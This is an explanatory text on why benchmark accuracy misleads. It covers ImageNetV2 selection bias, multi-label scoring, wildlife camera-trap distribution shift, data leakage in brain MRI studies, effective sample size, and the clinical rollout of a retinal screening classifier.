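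Suppose there are two kinds of photographs, clear ones that 90% of all workers would select and unclear ones that 60% would select. Of 1,000 original ImageNet photographs, 800 are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them. Of 1,000 unfiltered Flickr candidates, only 200 are clear. Ten workers judge each photograph, and the replicator matches originals with candidates when exactly eight workers selected each. Exactly eight workers select a clear photograph with probability 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.194, and an unclear one with probability 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² = 0.121.

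| Photographs | Clear | Unclear | Mean true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all | 800 | 200 | 0.84 |
| Original, eight votes | 155 | 24 | 0.86 |
| Candidates, all | 200 | 800 | 0.66 |
| Candidates, eight votes | 39 | 97 | 0.69 |

Both groups with eight votes have a measured selection frequency of 0.8, but the true average is 0.86 for the original images and 0.69 for the new candidates. Most of the candidates with eight votes are unclear photographs that got that many by chance. The replicator has therefore replaced easier images with harder ones, even though the measured frequencies match exactly.

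Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of the bias for a simple model in which the true frequencies of the originals follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution and those of the candidates a Beta(α, β) distribution. With n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture of the two:

matched set = n/(n + α + β) · originals + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · candidates

For α = β = 2, the originals have a mean of 0.6 and the candidates a mean of 0.5. With ten workers per image, the matched set's mean is a weighted average of the two, with weights of 10/14 and 4/14, which is 0.571. Forty workers raise it to 0.591, but no finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

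Engstrom and colleagues could not detect the problem from the votes used to choose the images, because the images were chosen so that those votes would match. They therefore collected 40 new judgments per image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. Workers now selected the original images 85.2% of the time on average and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with good records, which probably explains the higher percentages but should have affected both sets equally. They also found the bias in the original data, where repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

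They then estimated how accurate a classifier would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the originals:

adjusted accuracy = ∫ P(correct | s) · p₁(s) ds

Here s is the true selection frequency, P(correct | s) is the classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with that frequency, and p₁(s) is the distribution of s among the original images. Treating the 40-worker shares as exact reduced the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The jackknife, a standard correction for the remaining noise, reduced it to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5 points. The size of the unexplained gap depends on the method, but all three methods remove at least half of the original gap.

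This account is compatible with Recht and colleagues' view that the images are harder, and it explains how the harder images got in. But it weakens their argument about overfitting. After the correction, a gain of one point on the original set corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points on ImageNetV2, with a margin of 0.09, so newer models no longer have a clear extra advantage. Their gains also show no clear sign of shrinking, which overfitting would normally cause.

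Engstrom and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining 3.6 points may also be bias. Their noise model does not account for some workers selecting more images than others regardless of what the pictures show. Standards may also have changed between the two projects. The original images had already satisfied the earlier workers when the later workers judged them, while the new images had to satisfy only the later workers.

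### Photographs with several objects

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024, revised 2025), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue that much of the fall in accuracy comes from scoring each image against a single label. They tested 315 classifiers trained on ImageNet. With one reference label per image, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original set. When they accepted any valid label, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. They attribute the change to images with several valid labels, which make up about 16% of the original set and 48% of ImageNetV2.

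Those two percentages come from different annotation projects. The 16% comes from ReaL, whose raters judged up to eight suggested labels per image and never saw about half of the images. The 48% comes from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by the same lead author. Two annotators examined every ImageNetV2 image alongside 20 labels suggested by EVA-02. Five more experienced annotators then revised the 6,425 images on which the first two disagreed with each other or with the original label.

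A more thorough search finds more labels, as ReImageNet did on the original set. Shankar and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each set themselves and found rates of 30.0% and 34.4%. That difference of 4.4 points has a margin of error of about 4.1, so it is barely distinguishable from no difference at all. (It is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 they sampled.)

By a rough calculation, such a difference could explain only a little of the fall in accuracy. On the original set, Tsipras and colleagues found top-1 accuracy about 10 points lower on images with several objects. If the share of such images rises by 4.4 points, as Shankar and colleagues' rates imply, overall accuracy should fall by 0.044 × 10, or about 0.4 points. Even a rise from 16% to 48% would account for only 3.2 points. The accuracy gap may be larger on ImageNetV2, but with the 4.4-point rise, even a 50-point gap would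 explain only 2.2 points of the fall.

The gap probably shrinks under multi-label scoring largely because annotators searched harder for labels on ImageNetV2, so more answers count as correct there. A fair comparison needs labels for both sets from the same team. Shankar and colleagues' human experiment used such labels and allowed several per image. People's lead over the best model on the object classes still grew from 4 to 11 points on ImageNetV2, which missing second labels can't easily explain.

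When any valid label counted as correct, 237 of the 315 models tested by Anzaku and colleagues still lost at least a point on ImageNetV2. These results don't support the statement in their conclusion that models on average do equally well or better on ImageNetV2.

### A formula that cannot give the published scores

Anzaku and colleagues also propose a stricter metric, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA), meant to check whether a classifier finds all the valid labels. If an image has g valid labels, the classifier's g highest-scoring classes count as its answers. The printed formula then computes the share of all 1,000 classes on which the answers and the labels agree about whether the class is present. It averages this share over images with the same number of labels, and then over those groups. By this metric, the gap between the two ImageNet sets shrinks to between 0 and 6 points.

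The trouble is that almost every class is absent from almost every image. If an image has two valid labels and the classifier gets both wrong, it has missed two classes and named two false ones. It still agrees with the labels on the other 996 classes, for a score of 99.6%. In general, the lowest possible score for an image with g labels is

1 − 2g/1000

The published scores of individual models are for PatchML, a set of artificial images that Anzaku and colleagues made by placing 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9 cropped objects on a black background. The lowest possible scores for these groups are 99.6%, 99.4%, 99.2%, 98.8% and 98.2%, which average 99.04%. A classifier that recognised nothing would therefore score about 99%, yet the ten best models have published scores of 67.1% to 74.5%.

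The formula could also mean averaging over every label count from 0 to 9, with the five empty groups counted as zero. No classifier could then score above 50%, so this reading doesn't give the published numbers either.

The published scores may come from a different calculation than the printed formula. Anzaku and colleagues describe ASMA as an extension of "example-based accuracy", which usually means the number of correctly predicted labels divided by the number of distinct labels among the image's labels and the classifier's predictions combined. If an image has three labels and the classifier predicts two of them plus one wrong label, the score is 2/4, or 50%. A metric of this kind could produce scores around 70%, but the printed formula cannot, so the reported gap of 0 to 6 points is hard to interpret. Even with a corrected formula, the comparison would still depend on labels from two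 different projects.

### Wrong labels in ImageNetV2 and other derived sets

Wrong labels can also lower measured accuracy. ImageNetV2's labels were checked by hand, and Volkov and colleagues used a method that doesn't require relabelling the images to estimate how many errors remain. They selected the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer differed from the reference label. It differed for 11.15% of 6,801 images on ImageNetV2, compared with 4.74% on the original ImageNet photographs, scored against the corrected ReImageNet labels.

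They take the 4.74% as the rate at which the two models are wrong together, and attribute the rest of the 11.15% to bad labels:

(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 = 436 images

They applied the same calculation to five other test sets that use ImageNet's classes, each time measuring the models' error on just the classes in that set:

| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Their answer differs from the label | Their error on ImageNet, corrected labels | Estimated wrong labels |
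|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds, on the assumption that the two models behave the same way on every set. This assumption is doubtful for ImageNetV2 if its photographs are harder, because the models would then make more shared errors on correctly labelled images. It is even more doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that a classifier had misclassified, and for the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. In Volkov and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, all ten models were less accurate on toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-label images as a whole.

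The scoring probably also differs between the columns. The corrected ImageNet labels list several valid classes where needed, but ImageNetV2 has one label per image. If Volkov and colleagues used those single labels, part of the 11.15% is correct answers that name a second object in the image.

The comparison also does not show that ImageNetV2 has worse labels than ImageNet, although Volkov and colleagues conclude that derived sets amplify ImageNet's errors. The 4.74% is an error rate of two models under corrected labels. The same team found that the original ImageNet labels are wrong for about 12% of the images, while 436 errors would be 4.4% of ImageNetV2. Scoring the two models against ImageNet's original labels would give a fairer comparison.

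### Accuracy on the line

The original accuracy of a model predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 remarkably well. Recht and colleagues found the closest fit after transforming both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, and so stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On these axes, the models lie close to a straight line:

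Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% on the original validation set and 44.0% on ImageNetV2 become 0.164 and −0.151, and PNASNet-large's 82.9% and 72.2% become 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has slope u = 0.94 and intercept v = −0.305. It predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 66.7% for ResNet-152 and 62.0% for VGG-19, and the models actually scored 67.0% and 61.9%. A developer could use this method to estimate a new model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 without testing it there.

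Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they don't claim it is the true explanation.

1. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
2. Each classifier has a skill s and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). This is the chance that a standard normal number ε is at most s − τ, or equivalently that ε + τ is at most s.
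3. The sum ε + τ is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).
4. The probit of the accuracy is therefore (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill on either test set. Eliminating s gives a line with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), where 1 marks the original set and 2 the new one.

If the new images are harder on average, v is negative and every model loses accuracy, but the order of the models stays the same. The derivation assumes that each classifier has a single skill that applies to both sets and that the same images are difficult for all classifiers.

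In 2021 John Miller and colleagues named the pattern "accuracy on the line" and reported it for many other pairs of test sets. They also found exceptions, including some artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and a set of tissue images.

Volkov and colleagues' 2026 results contain a clear exception within ImageNet itself. Their annotators marked objects that a person can identify only by reading text in the picture. Among the images with one listed class, 284 have this mark:

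| Model | All images with one listed class | Those that require reading text |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| DINOv3 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0% | 91.6% |

EfficientNetV2 leads Qwen3-VL by nearly 13 points on all the images but trails it by more than 9 on those with text. Since u is positive, no line of the kind above can pass through both models. The exception isn't limited to classifiers versus language models, because DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 score almost the same overall but differ by 8 points on the text images. With only 284 text images, each figure for them has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, but the reversal between EfficientNetV2 and Qwen3-VL is too large to be chance.

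Another exception is that Gemma 4 overtakes EVA-02 on tight crops of single objects. ImageNetV2 kept the mix of images close to the original, so the models' strengths and weaknesses mattered about equally on both sets. When the mix changes, a model's rank on ImageNet can be a poor guide to its rank in deployment.

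## Wildlife cameras moved to new places

ImageNetV2 was meant to match an old test set as closely as possible, but when biologists set up a wildlife camera in another valley, the new pictures differ from the old ones in background, light and mix of animals. A species classifier that did well at the old cameras may do much worse at the new one.

A camera trap is a fixed camera that a sensor triggers when something warm or moving passes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used camera traps to study how well classifiers work in new places. Its cameras took up to five frames per trigger, about a second apart, so the frames in a burst are often nearly identical. The background stays the same for months, except for weather and plant growth. Many frames are empty because wind or rising heat set off the sensor, or because the animal had already left. According to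 *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), something other than an animal may trigger up to 70% of the photographs at a location. Each place also has its own mix of species.

Wildlife camera images can break both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. If frames from one burst end up in both the training set and the test set, the test images are not independent of the training images, and the measured accuracy is too high. If the camera moves, the new images no longer follow the training distribution, and the accuracy in use usually falls. Both problems can occur together when a developer reports an inflated score and then installs the classifier somewhere new.

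### Familiar and new cameras

Most earlier systems had been trained and tested at the same camera locations, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019). Beery, Van Horn and Perona also tested at new locations. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in one region, the American Southwest, so that the species would vary little between locations. Nine randomly chosen cameras supplied the test images for new locations, and a tenth supplied the validation images. For the other ten cameras, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days, which kept bursts of images from being divided between the training and test sets.

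They then trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal, leaving out the empty frames. Its top-1 error was about twice as high at the new cameras:

| Input | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 |
| Animal cropped out of the image | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 |
| Cropped animal, most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% | 8.7 |

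The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so Beery and colleagues doubt that the mix explains the difference. More pictures from the same places helped little. Training on all the cropped images from the ten cameras, instead of a quarter of those images, raised accuracy at the new cameras from 80.6% to 83.4%.

### How the background can stand in for the animal

Training rewards a network for using anything in the picture that predicts the label, and at a fixed camera the background does predict it. The background reveals which camera took the picture, and some cameras see far more coyotes than others. If the animal's appearance does not depend on the background once the species is known, Bayes' rule gives

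odds of coyote to bobcat = (odds from the background) × (likelihood ratio from the animal)

Suppose coyotes outnumber bobcats nine to one at a training camera. A blurred night picture shows a shape that is three times as likely to appear in a picture of a bobcat as in a picture of a coyote. The odds are then 9 × 1/3, or three to one, in favor of a coyote, so "coyote" is the best answer at this camera and will be right for 75% of such pictures.

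Now a biologist puts a camera in similar-looking scrub where the two species are equally common. The correct odds for the same blurred shape are three to one for a bobcat. A network that still applies the old background odds labels it "coyote" and is wrong 75% of the time. The old odds would do less harm with a sharp picture, because strong evidence from the animal outweighs the background. But camera traps take many pictures in the dark, through bushes or of only half an animal.

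Beery and colleagues give the example of a commercial image-tagging service that recognised cows in a pasture. For a cow on a beach, however, its top five tags were about water, sand and the absence of people.

Their results with cropped animals suggest that the background is part of the problem in camera traps too. Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it cut the increase in error at new locations from 22.0 to 11.4 points. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) reports a similar pattern on the same data, with accuracy at new locations falling by roughly 30% on whole images and around 15% on crops. However, cropping also shows the network more detail of the animal, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of the background. The relative increase in error was also slightly larger with crops (140%) than with whole images (115%). Cropping leaves some background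 around the animal and does not remove differences in lighting and camera angle.

Models transferred to new cameras better when finding animals than when identifying their species. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors to draw a box around each animal, and scored them by mean average precision, which combines how many animals a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The score fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones. When they counted only the most confident box in each burst of photos, the score was about 85% at both. Many later systems therefore use one network to find the animal and another to identify its species.

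### A larger test with 323 cameras

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten tests of distribution shift, included a version of the iWildCam data. It has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries and 182 classes, one of which is "empty". They describe the training images as draws from a mixture of cameras,

P(train) = Σ q_d · P_d

where P_d is the distribution of pictures from camera d and q_d is that camera's share. A camera installed later has q_d = 0, so nothing in the training set comes from its distribution.

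Their main measure was macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. For each species, precision P is the share of the images given its label that really show it, and recall R is the share of its images that get the label. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average over all species. A standard network trained on 243 of the cameras gave these results:

| Test images | Number of images | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
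|---|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 8,154 | 47.0% | 75.7% |
| 48 new cameras (test set) | 42,791 | 31.0% | 71.6% |
| 32 other new cameras (validation set) | 14,961 | 37.4% | 62.7% |

On the test set of new cameras, macro F1 fell by 16 points but accuracy fell by only 4. Accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, and "empty" alone accounts for about a third of the images. A biologist looking for a rare cat would learn more from macro F1.

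Accuracy also differs by 9 points between the two groups of new cameras, even though cameras were assigned to them at random. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to different shares of empty frames. They tested three training methods designed to cope with such shifts, and the best raised macro F1 on the test set only from 31.0% to 32.8%.

### Species classifiers at new sites in 2026

Recent classifiers start from networks trained on far more pictures. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) adapts an openly released European classifier to 28 British classes and pairs it with MegaDetector, a widely used program that finds the animals in images. Macro F1 was 0.99 on cropped test images from Fergus's own archive, but 0.85 on 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a separate citizen-science project, where accuracy was 88.8%.

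The fall from 0.99 to 0.85 overstates the loss at new sites, because two of the 14 species in the MammalWeb set have only three images each. The average F1 of the other twelve is 0.91. The MammalWeb test also required the system to find the animals first. It gave an animal label to 30% of the empty frames and labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that was not in the test set. Older networks lost more: in a study of Canadian parks by Schneider and colleagues, which Fergus cites, the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

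In a second paper, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), Fergus tested classifiers of African wildlife on pictures from three countries, taken at sites absent from his own models' training data. His two-stage system, MegaDetector followed by a regional classifier, classified 90.1% of them correctly. Two single-stage networks trained on the same regional data scored about 55%, largely because they missed a quarter of the animals. He attributes the gap to the two-stage design, but MegaDetector was also trained on millions of pictures from many other projects, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the design from that of the extra data.

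SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels from around the world, scored 53.0% on the same pictures. When it was unsure, it often gave a broader group such as "bovidae". These answers counted as wrong here but may be useful in a survey.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, at 546 cameras without adapting it to any of them. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers gave the model a list of the species at each camera and used only pictures in which a detector had confidently found an animal.

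Jeon and colleagues also found that the distribution of pictures from a fixed camera changes over time. They retrained the model on a camera's past pictures and tested it on the next period, typically a month. Across 20 cameras, simple retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, while a more careful method raised it to 82.2%. They blame the small number of pictures of some species, as well as changes in the backgrounds and in the animals that appear. Beery and colleagues had alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date introduced seasonal changes. Their error at familiar cameras may therefore underestimate the error in the following season.

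### Near-copies on both sides of a split

When the training set holds a near-copy of a test image, training has already adjusted the network to give the right answer for almost the same picture. If a share s of the test images have such copies, then

measured accuracy = s · (accuracy on copies) + (1 − s) · (accuracy on new scenes)

If 30% of the test images have copies in the training set, and the classifier is 99% accurate on those images and 80% accurate on the rest, its measured accuracy is 85.7%. Its expected accuracy on animals not yet photographed, even at the same cameras, is 80%.

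Splitting camera-trap images at random makes such copies likely. To avoid them, Fergus first grouped images whose filenames showed that they belonged together, but this worked for only 38% of his archive. He therefore also compared every pair of images by their network features and by a compact fingerprint of light and dark areas. He linked similar pairs, which sorted 48,364 images into 27,357 groups, and kept each group whole when he split the archive.

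A later check found no near-copies of training images in the validation and test sets, but 16% to 18% of the images in those sets shared a camera view with a training image. Familiar backgrounds could therefore have raised the score of 0.99.

Even a test set from a different project can contain copies. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 images he first selected from MammalWeb were byte-for-byte identical to images in his archive. He removed every burst that contained one, which left 20,212 images for the final test. His check would have missed resized or re-saved copies.

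### Slices of one patient's brain

Medical researchers make the same mistake with patients instead of cameras. They often cut three-dimensional MRI brain scans into flat slices to train an ordinary image classifier. If they shuffle all the slices before splitting them into training and test sets, slices from the same patient end up in both. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this matters by training the same networks on data split randomly by slice and on data split by patient.

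| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by patient | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's disease | 200 | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's disease | 200 | 68.7% | 96.9% |
| PPMI, Parkinson's disease | 200 | 48.1% | 96.1% |
| Versilia, Parkinson's disease | 34 | 51.4% | 92.6% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 50.8% | 93.7% |

These results are for one of the three networks, and the other two show the same pattern. Half the people in each disease dataset were patients and half were healthy, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. For Parkinson's disease, the network had learned nothing that carried over to new people, but splitting the data by slice made it look almost perfect.

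Yagis and colleagues labelled each person "patient" or "healthy" at random, so no feature of the disease could predict the label. But all slices from one person had the same label, so a network that recognised the person's brain could repeat the label it had learned in training. The network had memorised its training images, as in the earlier experiment with scrambled labels, but here the memorisation also produced a high test score.

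Scores from the patient split may understate what a better network could do. The networks in the table reached 100% on the training slices of the Alzheimer's datasets, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that measures against such overfitting might have raised the scores for new patients. Higher scores would narrow the gap for Alzheimer's disease, but they would not make a method that gives 94% on random labels reliable.

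They list nine published studies with clear leakage of this kind, with accuracies from 90% to almost 100%. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* failed to replicate another study, but came much closer to the published accuracy after splitting the data by slice. Leakage also occurs in studies that use recordings of electrical brain activity. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease scored 99.8% when segments from one person could appear in both the training and test sets.

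It is hard to tell how common the problem still is. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, found that around 31% of studies used slices or patches, and that those that did so with convolutional networks seldom reported whether they had split their data by patient. Some may have done so without reporting it.

### How many independent images a test set is worth

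Even with no copies in the training set, predictions for test images from the same camera tend to be right or wrong together, which widens the margin of error. Suppose a test set has n images, with m from each location. Each result is again 1 or 0, with variance v = a(1 − a) at accuracy a. Results for two images from the same location have correlation r, and results from different locations are independent.

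1. The sum of the m results at one location has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv. Its variance is mv + m(m − 1)rv, or mv[1 + (m − 1)r].
2. There are n/m independent locations, so the variance of the sum over all images is nv[1 + (m − 1)r].
3. Dividing the sum by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves v[1 + (m − 1)r]/n.
4. With independent images the variance would be v/n. The test set is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent images:

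effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 10,000 images split evenly among 100 locations with r = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the effective sample size is about 917. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

If each location has its own accuracy and its images are otherwise independent, the correlation r is the variance of those accuracies divided by a(1 − a), where a is their average. At an average of 90%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between locations with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. The spread that Jeon and colleagues found across 546 cameras suggests that such differences are not unusual.

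More pictures from the same cameras soon stop helping. With 100 locations and r = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.1 = 1,000, however many images each camera takes. Spreading the 10,000 images over 1,000 cameras would raise it to 5,263. By the same formula, if r were 0.1, the images from the nine new cameras of Beery and colleagues would count as at most 90 independent images, so the 19.6% error on them would have a margin of about 8 percentage points.

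Unequal numbers of images per location reduce the effective sample size further. If location i supplies mᵢ images, the m in the formula becomes Σmᵢ²/n, and the busiest cameras dominate it. If one camera took 5,050 of the 10,000 images and 99 others took 50 each, the effective sample size would be only 39. In the iWildCam data, the number of images per location ranges from 1 to 8,494.

Fergus computed intervals with a bootstrap that redraws whole groups of images instead of single images, first by burst and then by contributor (the person who uploaded the pictures). On 1,850 images from contributors who had no copies in his archive, SpeciesNet scored 79.1% when broader labels such as "squirrel" counted as correct. The standard formula gives this score a margin of error of 1.9 points. Redrawing bursts raises the margin to 2.7 points, and redrawing contributors raises it to 7.2, about the same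 as for 120 independent images.

Grouping images by contributor instead of by burst can change a conclusion. On the full set of 20,212 images, the European classifier DeepFaune was 2.6 points more accurate than Fergus's first British version. The 95% interval for this difference was 1.8 to 3.3 points when images were grouped by burst, but −0.2 to 4.6 when they were grouped by contributor. DeepFaune's lead is clear for these contributors' pictures, but it might not hold for a new set of contributors.

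### Splitting by group

Each group of related images should go entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. How to group them depends on how people will use the classifier. Keeping each burst together stops near-copies from appearing in both sets, but the same backgrounds still appear in both. That is acceptable if the cameras will stay where they are, though testing on later months is then better than testing on alternate days. If the cameras will move, the test images should come only from cameras not used in training. For a hospital classifier, they should come from new patients.

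A split by camera measures average accuracy on the held-out cameras, which is a fair estimate for new cameras only if they are placed in much the same way as those in the dataset. If every camera stood in a forest, no split of the images can show how well the classifier would work in a desert, where species missing from its list may also appear. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes a British mammal detector, cautions that the detector's test score does not by itself show that performance will transfer to a new site, camera model or season.

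A test split drawn from one region can greatly underestimate how much accuracy falls in another. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that a version of the vision-language model CLIP, adapted to African camera-trap images, correctly classified 84.8% of African images and 16.2% of American ones. The species also differed between the two regions, so the change in background explains only part of the drop.

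Jeon and colleagues consider predicting whether a model will work at a new site an open problem. For now, the surest way to find out is to test the model on labeled pictures from that site. If a classifier is right on 80% of 300 pictures, each from a separate burst, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. Pictures from a single month would still be a poor guide to accuracy in the next season, and even separate bursts may show the same few animals.

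## Retinal screening taken from the laboratory to clinics

Photographs from a clinic, like those from a new camera site, can differ from a classifier's test images. Google built a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness, and tested it on stored photographs in 2016. Later versions were used in clinics in Thailand and India. The software did about as well as specialists on the clinic photographs it graded, but it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, and the usual accuracy figures exclude those.

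Medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity instead of a single accuracy figure. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

### The 2016 evaluation on stored photographs

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) developed the classifier on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The software averaged the outputs of ten networks to detect "referable" disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy (on a scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative) or signs of macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. The networks also estimated whether a photograph was good enough to grade.

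The evaluation was retrospective, so it used photographs that clinics had already taken. One test set, EyePACS-1, had 9,963 images from 4,997 patients at American screening sites. The other, Messidor-2, had 1,748 images from 874 patients at three French hospitals. The reference label was the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists. Gulshan and colleagues chose two thresholds in advance, one for high specificity and one for high sensitivity:

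| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |

The French results are encouraging because none of the development photographs came from France. EyePACS-1 was an easier test in this respect, since many of the development photographs came from the same American screening network.

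All these figures cover only photographs that the ophthalmologists considered fully gradable. They exclude 1,158 of the 9,946 usable EyePACS-1 images, or 11.6%. Gulshan and colleagues also tested the software on all 9,946, counting an ungradable photograph as a reason for referral. At the high-sensitivity threshold, sensitivity was 96.7% and specificity was 84.0%, so the software flagged 16% of the images that needed no referral, up from 6.6% when it was tested only on gradable images. Tests on Messidor-2 could not have revealed this problem, because only three of its images were ungradable.

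### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

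Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when eleven clinics started using the retinal screening software. Over eight months, they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. A separate, concurrent trial measured the software's accuracy.

The software included a gradability check, which rejected photographs below a set quality. The check is similar to the scores meant to keep ImageNet classifiers from labelling unknown objects, but its task is easier because developers can train it on photographs that ophthalmologists have marked as gradable or not, and because it looks for poor retinal photographs rather than pictures of something else.

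In the Thai clinics, the check rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, mentions blur and dark areas that could hide parts of the eye the software needed to analyze. The magazine article attributes the rejections to training on high-quality scans, but this is at most part of the explanation, because about a quarter of the 69,598 development images that Gulshan and colleagues checked for quality were not fully gradable. The strictness of the check also matters, because a lower threshold would have let more of the clinics' photographs through, probably with some loss of accuracy.

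Staff told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* puts the upload time at 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

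During the study, the researchers changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. This prevented some unnecessary trips but brought back the specialist work that the software was supposed to save.

The software did help in other ways. Beede and colleagues found that before it arrived, most nurses felt able to say whether an eye looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. With it, they could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

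### Why photographs fail the check

Image quality depends on the camera operator as well as the lighting, and both vary between clinics. MDedge, a medical news site, reports a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, and a trained photographer took them in the specialty clinics. The patients may also have differed, so the operators may not account for the whole gap.

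In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Google's software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. They suggest this is because older people more often have clouding in the lens or elsewhere in the eye, and pupils that do not open fully.

Gulshan and colleagues found that the software performed almost equally well with and without drops to widen the pupil, so narrow pupils need not make it less accurate on the photographs it grades. But they measured this only on gradable images, so the result does not show how many more photographs would be ungradable without drops.

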